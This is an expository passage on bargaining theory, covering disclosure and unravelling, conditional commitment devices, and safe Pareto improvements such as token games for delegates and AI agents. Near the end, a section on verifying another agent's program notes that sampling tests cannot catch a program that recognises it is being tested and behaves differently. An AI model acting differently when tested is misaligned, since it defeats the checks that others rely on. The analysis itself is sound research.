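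Private information can make traders miss deals that would benefit both of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. They showed that if the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, then no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it or some trader expects to lose by taking part.

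For example, suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Procedures with the highest total gains then produce a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. In one such procedure, each trader names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 51.7, a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48.3, and they don't trade. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

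The theorem can fail if each trader has only a few possible values. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that traders can only report their values, so it doesn't cover traders who can prove them.

### Why silence can give a secret away

An agent that can prove a fact may still prefer to hide it. A buyer who proves that she would pay up to 60 invites the seller to ask for 60. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses settings where a party that learns the other's type offers the worst terms the other would accept. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured how much language model agents lose by disclosing information when they bargain for users. In cases where the agents reached a deal both with and without a single sentence of disclosure, including the sentence lowered a standardised measure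 of their gains by about 0.3. The counterparty followed fixed rules, so the size of the loss depends partly on how those rules used the information.

But keeping quiet can also reveal something. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the classic argument in 1981. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000. The seller knows its value and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If all sellers kept quiet, each would get $2,500, so those with cars worth $3,000 or $4,000 would prove their value. Buyers would then expect an unproven car to be worth $1,500, so the seller of a $2,000 car would also prove its value. Only sellers of $1,000 cars would still keep quiet, so buyers would infer that any unproven car is worth $1,000. Game theorists call this process unravelling.

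The same thing happens in the pie game if Bob can prove his strength without revealing anything else. A strong Bob does so and gets 41 instead of 40. Alice infers that a silent Bob is weak and offers him 11. They never fight, and she averages 83.

Unravelling depends on several conditions:

- **Buyers must know that the seller has proof.** If half of all sellers have none, buyers can't be sure what silence means. An unproven car then sells for about $2,167, and a seller who could prove that his is worth $2,000 keeps quiet. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show in a general model that doubt about what the informed side knows eliminates truth-telling as an equilibrium.
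- **Proof must be cheap.** If it costs $600, the seller of the $2,000 car would net $1,400 by proving its value and $1,500 by staying silent.
- **The favourable facts must be provable.** *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models agents that can conceal a capability but cannot fake one they lack. Such an agent can prove that it is strong. If it would gain by looking weak, it has no way to prove that it isn't hiding something.
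- **Proof must not expose anything else that the other side can exploit.** DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, concentrate on this problem, using a model of war that the pie example follows.

To see the last problem, suppose that Bob has left one of two places unguarded, and that inspectors who check his strength will also learn which one. If Alice raids the unguarded place, she gains 5 and he loses 15. If she raids the other, she loses 10. She therefore raids only if she knows which place is unguarded. A strong Bob who admits the inspectors gets 41 from the deal but loses 15 in the raid, which leaves him with 26. He keeps them out because he can get 40 by fighting instead.

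Disclosure would work again if he could prove his strength separately. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI agents may face the same difficulty if proving one fact means handing over source code or a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts.

### Disclosing only to a matching device

Their solution is to let Bob disclose his type only if Alice has committed herself to using it in an agreed way. They extend the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, which choose an action in response to the other player's device. The new game has four stages:

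1. Chance draws the players' types from probabilities that everyone knows, and each player learns only their own type.
2. The players submit devices at the same time. Each device contains a rule for disclosure and a rule for action, and both can depend on the other devices.
3. Each device decides, for each other player, whether to disclose its owner's type. It can disclose the true type or nothing, but never a false one.
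4. The devices choose actions, using the types disclosed to them and a random signal that they all share.

The main result is a folk theorem. It replaces the threat point with a condition called interim individual rationality, where "interim" refers to the stage at which players know their own types but not the others'. A player's target payoffs meet the condition if the other players have a punishment such that, for every type t of that player:

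target payoff of type t ≥ the most that type t can expect against the punishment

The same punishment has to work for all the player's types, because the punishers may not know which one they face. The player doesn't know the punishers' types either, so its expectation is an average over the types they might have.

The theorem states that payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when they meet this condition and the players could achieve them through a joint plan based on their true types. The plan can randomise using the shared signal. These payoffs include every efficient outcome that satisfies the condition.

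In the pie game, suppose the target gives a weak Bob 15 and a strong Bob 50, with no raid. Bob's device discloses his type and accepts these shares if Alice's device is the agreed one. Otherwise it discloses nothing and refuses every offer. Alice's device makes the agreed offers if Bob's device is the agreed one, and otherwise offers nothing.

Neither Alice nor Bob gains by submitting anything else. If Alice does, they fight, and she averages at most 24. If Bob does, he gets at most 10 when he is weak and at most 40 when he is strong.

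| | Weak Bob gets | Strong Bob gets | Alice averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 11 | 40, after a fight | 71.2 |
| Unconditional disclosure, no weak point | 11 | 41 | 83 |
| Unconditional disclosure, with a weak point | 11 | 40, after a fight | 71.2 |
| Conditional disclosure, with a weak point | 15 | 50 | 78 |

Neither device has to wait for the other to disclose, because each checks only which device the other player submitted. Programs that cooperate only with their copies work the same way.

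When one of three or more players abandons the agreed device, the others still disclose their types to one another so they can coordinate a punishment. They tell the deviator nothing, because a punishment that works against an uninformed player may fail against an informed one. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier designed devices that disclosed types unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this leaves the punishers open to exploitation, so those devices can sustain fewer outcomes.

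In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot verify their types. Her equilibria must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by being treated as another. The target of 15 and 50 is not incentive compatible, because a weak Bob would claim to be strong. Offering 41 to both types is incentive compatible and prevents fights, but leaves Alice with only 59.

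Conditional disclosure can help even when the players have no weak point to protect. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, although both could. A firm that values the good at 80 bids 32 and makes an average profit of 32. If both firms disclosed on condition that the one with the higher value bids a token amount and the other bids nothing, that firm's average profit would be almost 64.

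### A program that discloses on condition

Devices that recognise only the agreed device are as brittle as programs that recognise only their copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that looks at how other programs behave. It extends Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates without looking. The new program answers two questions, whether to disclose and how to act. With two players, it works roughly as follows:

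- **When it has to act,** it runs the other program to see whether that program discloses. If so, it runs the program again to see how it acts. It plays its part of the target if the other program passes both tests, and otherwise punishes.
- **When it has to decide on disclosure,** it discloses if the other program would disclose and play its part of the target.
- **With a small probability e,** it discloses without checking, or plays its part of the target after checking only that the other program discloses.

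A shared random number for each level of simulation determines when the programs skip these checks. As with Cooper and colleagues' programs, a simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation.

Skipping checks can let a deviator gain, but DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the gain is at most u × (1/(1 − e)² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100 and e is 0.01, the limit is about 2. But the simulations are certain to end only once two successive levels have random numbers below e. With e at 0.01, that takes about 10,100 levels on average, and each level can run the next one twice, so the programs would have to store and reuse results to finish in any practical time. Raising e to 0.1 reduces the average to 110 levels but raises the limit on a deviator's gain to about 23.

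The program also sometimes punishes another program that would have cooperated. To make sure it finishes when it faces an unfamiliar program, it occasionally runs a shortened version that stops as soon as it tries to run another program.

### What the players must be able to prove and agree on

Showing Alice the program may itself reveal Bob's type, if the code contains it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private facts in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent's device had refused to disclose.

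*NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses a related arrangement for inventors, who must reveal an invention to sell it but risk the buyer using it without paying. The two sides' AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to prevent outsiders from reading or altering what happens inside it. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the design, the environment releases the invention and the payment commitment together, and only if the agents reach a deal. In the *NDAI Agreements* model, this allows full disclosure as long as the invention isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. If it is worth more, the inventor discloses only part of it.

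Some private facts are difficult to prove in any environment. Inspectors can count Bob's weapons but can't measure how much he wants the pie, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* allows for agents whose objectives and beliefs nobody can verify. Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders have this kind of private information, so conditional disclosure would help them only if they could prove what the object is worth to them. The devices must also be able to verify each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2022 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability that their theorem assumes. They doubted that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

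Even with perfect verification, Alice and Bob need to choose the same target. The theorem allows any target that gives Alice an average of at least 24 and gives Bob at least 10 if he is weak and 40 if he is strong. Suppose her device is set to give a strong Bob 50 and his is set to give him 60. The devices don't match, so his type stays secret and they fight. If the devices didn't match for either type of Bob, Alice would average 24, less than the 71.2 she gets without devices.

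## Playing a substitute game as the original would have been played

Alice and Bob may be able to make binding commitments and still not agree on an outcome, like the drivers in Chicken who each expect to win. They can avoid this problem by agreeing to play a different game. If they would play the new game just as they would have played the old one, and each outcome is at least as good for both as its counterpart in the old game, neither has to predict the outcome to know that the switch won't leave them worse off.

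*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a replacement a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. Π(G) denotes the outcome the players would reach in game G, though nobody needs to know what that outcome is. A game G′ is an SPI on G if every player is guaranteed to get at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G). *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the definition to any change in the players' programs that gives every player this guarantee.

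To compare two unknown outcomes, the players need assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such assumptions.

The first concerns strictly dominated actions, which give a player less than some other action whatever the other players do. The players never choose such an action, and removing it doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. Removing one action may make others dominated, and those can be removed too.

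The second is that once players have removed all dominated actions, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other by renaming actions and replacing each player's payoff v with mv + b, where m is positive. The numbers m and b can differ between players but not between outcomes. Changing payoffs this way doesn't change any best reply or equilibrium.

Under these assumptions, there are only two kinds of SPI. In a simple SPI, every outcome that might occur in the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that might have occurred in the old one. Agreeing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, because the players would otherwise both defect. In an isomorphism SPI, the two games have the same structure, and each new outcome only has to be at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old game. Bargaining usually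 requires the second kind.

### Instructing delegates

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original setting, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army.

| | Both raise armies | Neither raises an army |
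|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Going without an army is therefore dominated, so both countries arm. They go to war if both demand the desert.

The parliaments can do better by telling their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same payoffs as they would with armies, so by the second assumption they make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the outcome is the same.

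A ban on armies would not be an SPI by itself. A clash would then be worth 1 to each country, so each commission would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would demand it and get 1, which is worse for a country that would have got 2 by default.

Each parliament's instruction must depend on the other parliament giving a matching one. Otherwise, a country could profit by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can make any SPI a program equilibrium, provided the default gives each player at least their threat point.

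Sometimes only one player has to give unusual instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that Bob's robot controls. Alice's robot gains by stealing from it, so Bob's robot guards it tightly, which makes both robots less productive. Each robot must also choose one of two projects. They do better if they choose the same one, but their owners disagree about which. Alice can forbid her robot to steal and tell it to value the projects as it would have while stealing. Bob's robot then relaxes its guard, and the robots choose projects as they would have before. Each owner gains at least 1, whichever projects the robots choose. Alice could instead order her robot to work on her favourite project, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Bob may already be in the habit of resisting such pressure.

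Finding an SPI for delegates can be hard. The parliaments have to match each action that survives the removal of dominated actions with some action in the full game, so that every outcome improves or stays the same. This resembles searching a large network for a copy of a smaller one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, although a proposed answer is easy to check. The search is manageable when only a few actions survive.

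Requiring safety can also rule out good deals. Suppose that in one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates would end up at payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time and at 0 and 4 otherwise, so each player averages 2. Both players would do better on average if they agreed to take 3 each. But that agreement isn't safe, because a player who would have got 4 gets only 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no SPI in this game achieves an average of 3 each.

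### Playing with tokens

The instructions to the commissions work only if each side believes that the other's commission really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. In 2025, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argued that this requires a great deal of insight into how the delegate decides, and that it seems unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decision in their own heads. They proposed token games, which the players can play for themselves with their ordinary preferences:

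1. The players agree on a table that translates each combination of tokens into actions in the real game, and bind themselves to follow it.
2. Each player secretly writes down a token, and they reveal the tokens at the same time.
3. The players carry out the actions in the table, using a shared random draw if the table requires one.

The tokens mean nothing in themselves, and players don't have to prove anything about how they chose them. Anyone who saw the tokens, the draw and the actions can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so a court could enforce those promises.

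Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments to this scheme and illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which Bob has a third option, to concede.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Bob always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so by default he never concedes and they play ordinary Chicken. But if he conceded, their payoffs would total 8 instead of 6, and the token game uses this extra 2.

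| | Bob's token is Dare | Bob's token is Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's token is Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Alice's token is Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in ordinary Chicken has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the two games are isomorphic. The players produce the new payoffs as follows:

| Tokens | What they do in the real game | Alice pays Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve | Nothing |
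| Alice Dare, Bob Swerve | Alice dares, Bob concedes | 3 |
| Alice Swerve, Bob Dare | Alice swerves, Bob concedes | 5 |
| Both Swerve | Alice swerves, Bob concedes | 4 |

The probability of 5/12 comes from setting the average payoff equal to −2. If they crash with probability p, each gets −9p + 3(1 − p) on average, which equals −2 when p is 5/12.

Suppose Alice would dare, and thinks Bob would dare too with probability y. Her expected payoff rises from 5 − 14y to 5 − 7y. If she is certain that Bob will swerve, she still gets 5, and he gets 3 instead of 1. If both dare because each wrongly believes the other will swerve, each gets −2 on average instead of −9. If they play the equilibrium in which each dares one time in six, their average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83, while the chance of a crash falls from about 2.8% to 1.2%.

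The remaining risk of a crash keeps the token game similar enough to Chicken for the players to treat it the same way. If the table replaced that risk with an even split of the 8, Dare would be the better token whatever the other player wrote. Both players would write it and get 4, so a driver who had expected 5 would refuse to take part.

The players also need something that binds them to the table, because once they have played their tokens, Alice would rather not pay and Bob would rather swerve than concede. A deposit can deal with both problems, but it can't enforce a crash that the draw requires, since both players would rather cancel it.

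### What other commitments can achieve

The players' options depend on what they can commit to. The simplest commitment is to give up certain actions, as in the ban on armies. Such an SPI exists only if the remaining game, once dominated actions are removed, is either better than the original outright or isomorphic to it with better corresponding outcomes. In their 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether any such SPI exists is NP-complete. Even checking a single proposal in which one player gives up one action is as hard as telling whether two networks are identical except for their node names.

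Token games are easier to analyse because a lottery can produce any payoffs between those of the original outcomes. A computer can find an SPI, or show that there is none, by linear programming. With two players, an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no lottery over outcomes gives one player more without giving the other less. An SPI exists if none of the outcomes that might occur by default is Pareto-optimal, but not if two of them are Pareto-optimal and have different payoffs. A token game can't change the payoffs of a Pareto-optimal outcome without making a player worse off, and if the formula mv + b leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, all three outcomes without a crash are Pareto-optimal, so plain tokens can't provide an SPI.

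Plain tokens do help in the 2025 paper's main example, where two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. By default, each claims only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two announcements give each country 2, and a naval clash gives each −10. Claiming the whole seaway is dominated, but if both countries claim it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. By randomizing over outcomes that include these, the countries can turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. (The paper lists −5.5 for a clash of tokens, but the formula gives −4, which is the expected payoff from a fair coin toss between −10 and 2.) The improvement is safe only on average, since a country whose tokens earn it 5 receives 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3.

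If exactly one default outcome is Pareto-optimal, it can help to let players burn utility, which means destroying something they value. In Chicken with the option to concede, that outcome is the one in which Alice swerves and Bob dares, which can't be improved without payments. It gives Bob his highest payoff but Alice a middling one, so her payoffs all have to stay the same. A token game could still raise Bob's other payoffs. But Alice has to get −9 when both dare, and the only lottery that gives her −9 is a certain crash, which also gives Bob −9. If she can burn utility, they can use a lottery that is better for Bob, and she can destroy what she gains from it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that for two players, burning works when the single Pareto-optimal outcome gives someone their highest default payoff and that player has at least one other default payoff. Where plain tokens fail, however,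 burning can benefit only one of the players.

Payments are much more powerful, because only the total payoff limits what the players can do. If every default outcome has a lower total than the best outcome in the full game, an SPI exists. One can also exist when some default outcomes have the highest total, provided that some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that this is the player's highest or lowest default payoff, and that the player gets a different payoff in at least one other default outcome. Suppose we change ordinary Chicken so that Alice gets 6 instead of 5 when she dares and Bob swerves. That outcome now has the highest total, 7, and gives Alice her highest payoff. A token game can turn each of her payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 and leave Bob's unchanged. This gives an SPI even though no action in the game is dominated.

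In ordinary Chicken, payments between the players don't help, because the three peaceful outcomes all total 6 but divide it differently. The players can instead sell a contract to an outsider before they play. They agree never to crash. If both write Dare, they swerve and each pay 12 to the contract's holder, which leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a crash. A buyer who expects both to write Dare one time in 36 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the contract. The players share the price, so each gains up to about 0.33 whatever happens.

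The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out if things go badly. It creates an SPI whenever the players can sell it for a positive price, which should be possible unless every default outcome already has the highest total payoff available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add conditions to keep the sale from affecting play. The players must not commit to strategies before the sale, the buyer must not influence them, and the price should stay hidden until they have played. The players must also be able to pay. The contract is not a safe improvement for the buyer, who is making an ordinary bet.

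To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing their delegates' aims | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| One fixed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Plain tokens | 9.0% | 8.0% |
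| Tokens and burning utility | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Changing their delegates' aims, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Tokens and payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Tokens with payments have a large lead in the middle column but a much smaller one in the last column. In 71% of the games where they produce an SPI, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to refuse the SPI, but also no reason to put effort into it.

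The percentages also depend on which actions the players consider irrational. When the researchers also removed actions dominated by a random mixture of other actions, the share of games with an SPI rose by 11% to 54%, depending on the method. Real disputes don't resemble games with random payoffs, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often any of them would work.

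### Would the players really play alike?

All these results depend on the two assumptions about play, and real agents may violate both.

Dominated actions may matter if the game is part of a larger interaction. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their first assumption generally fails if the players can make further commitments or play repeatedly. If Bob might have conceded in exchange for a favour next week, ordinary Chicken doesn't accurately describe what he would have done by default.

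Labels and context may also affect how people play a game. Schelling's focal points depend on features that a payoff table leaves out, such as which split looks natural. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game. The assumption would then apply only if the players carried that context over to the new game. Some context can't be carried over. For example, drivers who play Chicken to impress their friends may not impress them by writing "Dare" on a piece of paper.

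Rescaling the payoffs can also change how a player behaves. In theory, payoffs already include the player's attitude to risk, so turning −9 into −2 makes no difference if the other payoffs change to match. But if the numbers are really sums of money or guesses about damage, the player might take more risks when the worst outcome is milder.

The main defence of the assumption is that the new game has the same strategic structure. Any argument for daring that uses only best replies, dominance or equilibria applies to both games. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the two assumptions are consistent. They imagine giving each player a book with one page for every game without dominated actions, where isomorphic games share a page. A player who crosses out the dominated actions, finds the right page and follows its advice satisfies both assumptions. This proves that such players could exist,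 but not that people or AI systems behave this way.

Exact similarity matters more for some outcomes than for others. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, developed a framework that allows weaker assumptions, such as "if the first game would end in this outcome, the second would end in one of those". In the game where Bob can concede, suppose that both drivers would have swerved and got 3. Any combination of tokens except two Dares gives each at least 3, so their tokens need not match the moves they would have made. If they would have crashed, every combination is an improvement. But if Alice would have won 5, she is protected only if she writes Dare and Bob writes Swerve. Exact similarity therefore matters most to players who expect to win, who are also the hardest to persuade.

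Players who are less confident have more room for error. If both drivers write Dare with probability d, each gets 4 − 6d² on average, which is more than the 2.67 from the original equilibrium as long as d is below about 47%. They would still gain if tokens made them more than twice as likely to dare as before, but the improvement would no longer be safe whatever the players believe.

The 2025 framework also separates the logic of SPIs from the facts about behaviour. One can ask whether a finite list of assumptions linking pairs of games implies that one game is always better than another. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this question is co-NP-complete in general, so probably no fast method always works. For most natural assumptions, however, a few simple rules efficiently find every SPI that follows. One rule combines links between games into a chain. In their example, removing a dominated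 action turns one version of Chicken into a second, and replacing each payoff x with 2x + 4 turns the second into a third. Someone choosing a game for two friends can then conclude that the third is better for both than the first, without guessing how they would play either. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions, which experiments can test separately.

### Choosing among several improvements

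A game may have many SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In the game where Bob can concede, adding 1 to every payoff gives another SPI, because the two players' payoffs in each peaceful outcome then total exactly 8. Adding 2 to each of Alice's payoffs and leaving Bob's unchanged also gives an SPI.

| Change to the payoffs | Both Dare | Alice Dare, Bob Swerve | Alice Swerve, Bob Dare | Both Swerve |
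|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5v + 2.5 for both | −2, −2 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| v + 1 for both | −8, −8 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |
| v + 2 for Alice only | −7, −9 | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Alice prefers the last version to the second, and Bob prefers the second. They may also disagree about the two versions that treat them equally. If Alice plans to dare, she prefers adding 1 over halving the stakes when she thinks Bob is more than 6/7 likely to swerve. Expectations about the original game therefore affect the choice between SPIs, even though SPIs were meant to make those expectations irrelevant. The players again have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

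But failing to agree on an SPI does less harm than failing to agree in the original game, because the players can still play the original game and lose only the improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a player can avoid the dispute by accepting whichever SPI the other demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. In many bargaining games, accepting the other's SPI still removes the worst outcome. If both players are willing to do this, they need a rule for choosing an SPI, and in a symmetric game a symmetric one is a natural choice.

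Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random games to estimate how much such a player would give up. They assumed that default outcomes were equally likely and looked at games in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs. With tokens and payments, 8.4% of all games were of this kind. A player who accepted the other's favourite SPI got on average only 9% of the most they could have gained. A standard compromise, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, gave each 62% on average. When the players could only change their delegates' aims, these conflicts arose in 0.2% of games, and a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average 46% of their maximum gain. Payments make SPIs available in many more games, but they let either player claim nearly all of the gain.

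## Proving that one plays as one would have in another game

Token games rely on players treating a safer game like the original. An agent whose program others can inspect may be able to prove that it will do so.

Such a proof is useful when agents want to replace real conflict with simulated conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes agents that commit to bargain as they otherwise would have. If bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A lottery can replace the simulation. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, two parties would by default go to war over a territory. They agree instead that the first party gets it with the probability that it would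 have won the war. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a shorter explanation of the same work, that the parties may insist on different lotteries. If one wants its true odds of winning and the other wants an even draw, they may still fight.

### Why Bob wants proof

Suppose Bob demands 50 of a pie of 100, and Alice demands 50 with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise. If their demands conflict, each gets 10, so Bob expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. A simulated conflict would destroy much less of the pie and leave each with 40 on average.

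| | How often Alice demands 70 | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 20% | 42 |
| Simulated conflict, same demands | 20% | 48 |
| Simulated conflict, greedier demands | 100% | 40 |

Bob gains from the simulated conflict if Alice's demands stay the same, but loses if she now always demands 70. He breaks even if she demands 70 in 80% of cases.

Alice may well have a reason to become greedier. Suppose she thinks Bob will demand 30 with probability p and 50 otherwise. Demanding 50 gets her 50 either way. Demanding 70 gets her 70 if Bob demands 30, and a conflict if he doesn't. If the conflict is real, she should demand 70 only when p is above 2/3, but if it is simulated, p only has to be above 1/3. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

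Alice can reassure Bob without telling him what she will demand. If she proves that her demands are the same with either kind of conflict, he knows he will get the same as before when their demands are compatible, and 40 instead of 10 when they clash. He doesn't need to know that she demands 70 a fifth of the time, so he learns nothing he could use against her. Alice needs a similar proof from Bob, who has the same temptation.

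### Ways to prove it

The simplest way is to use the same decision module in both games. Alice puts everything that determines her demand into one part of her program, which the rest of the program calls regardless of the kind of conflict. The program looks up the kind of conflict only after a clash.

Bob doesn't have to understand how the module reaches its demands, so it could be a large neural network. But he has to check that it receives the same input in both cases, including the same description of how bad a clash would be. He also has to check that information about which conflict applies can't reach the module in any other way, such as through a stored memory or a message from Alice, and that the rest of the program passes on the module's demand unchanged. Finally, he needs evidence that the program he inspected is the one that will run.

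If Alice's program uses separate code for the two games, she can try to prove formally that both pieces produce the same demand for every input. Such a proof also covers situations nobody has tested, but it is hard to produce for neural networks.

Bob can also compare Alice's play under the two kinds of conflict by sampling. He runs her program on the same situations with each kind, using the same random numbers for both runs, and counts the mismatches. Without shared random numbers, two runs of Alice's policy would differ 32% of the time even if nothing had changed. If the true mismatch rate is r, the probability of seeing no mismatches in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is below 5% once r is above about 3/n. After 300 tests without a mismatch, Bob can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

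In the pie game, Bob needs only four tests if none of them shows a mismatch. He loses at most 10 from a mismatch and gains 6 on average from the simulated conflict if Alice's demands don't change, so he benefits on average if the mismatch rate is below 60%. Four tests without a mismatch show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 53%.

However, these figures apply only to situations like those he tested. They don't protect him from a program that recognises tests, or one that demands more only when the stakes are unusually high.

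### Why no method works for every program

Bob can't rely on a general procedure to compare any two programs correctly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

The problem remains even if all the programs Bob might have to compare are certain to finish. Suppose the input to Alice's program includes a whole number n, which can be of any size. The program demands 50 in a real conflict. In a simulated conflict, it first runs another program, M, for n steps, then demands 70 if M has finished and 50 if it hasn't. Alice's demands in real and simulated conflicts are the same for every n exactly when M never finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether her demands are the same could therefore determine whether any program M ever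 finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

This argument holds only if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If Alice's program has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes, Bob can run it on all of them. That is practical for a small game, but a negotiation with 20 messages, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, can go in 10^60 ways, which is too many to run. In a program game, the input is the other player's program, so the number of inputs can be infinite even if the base game is tiny.

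Alice can also avoid the problem by writing a program that is easy to check. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but Bob only has to check hers. They can agree on a template, such as a program with a single module for demands, and Bob can reject any program that doesn't fit. He will reject some programs that would have treated him just as well, but if the template is sound, he won't accept one that changes its demands.

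### Acting on what one would have done

Players who can reveal what they would have done by default can also commit to actions that depend on it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such commitments. The players agree on a table that assigns a new outcome to each default outcome. Each then reveals the action they would have taken, and they carry out the corresponding new outcome.

Revealing a default in this way is a demanding requirement, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld give examples where it is possible. A player might have planned to copy the strategy of a public figure, or to follow the recommendation of a paper that hasn't come out yet. If everyone knows about the plan, they can later check what the player would have done.

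If all players can reveal their defaults, they have an SPI whenever at least one possible default outcome is not Pareto-optimal. In ordinary Chicken, only the crash can be improved, and plain tokens can't improve it. With revealed defaults, the drivers can agree to both swerve if both would have dared, and otherwise to do what they would have done anyway. When they would have crashed, this raises each driver's payoff from −9 to 3. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such an improvement exists. It can also optimise for aims such as the highest expected total payoff.

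The agreement fails if the drivers can choose what to report, because both would report Dare, as they would in a token game with no risk of a crash. The token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld keep some of that risk but don't require anyone to reveal a default.

Sometimes one player can make such a commitment alone. In the earlier example of the two robots, Alice can commit her robot not to steal and to choose the project it would have chosen if it were stealing. Once Bob's robot relaxes its guard, Bob's payoff from every combination of projects is exactly 1 higher than before, so his robot has the same reasons for choosing one project over the other. Alice's payoffs don't have to keep the same structure, because her robot is committed to the choice it would have made by default.

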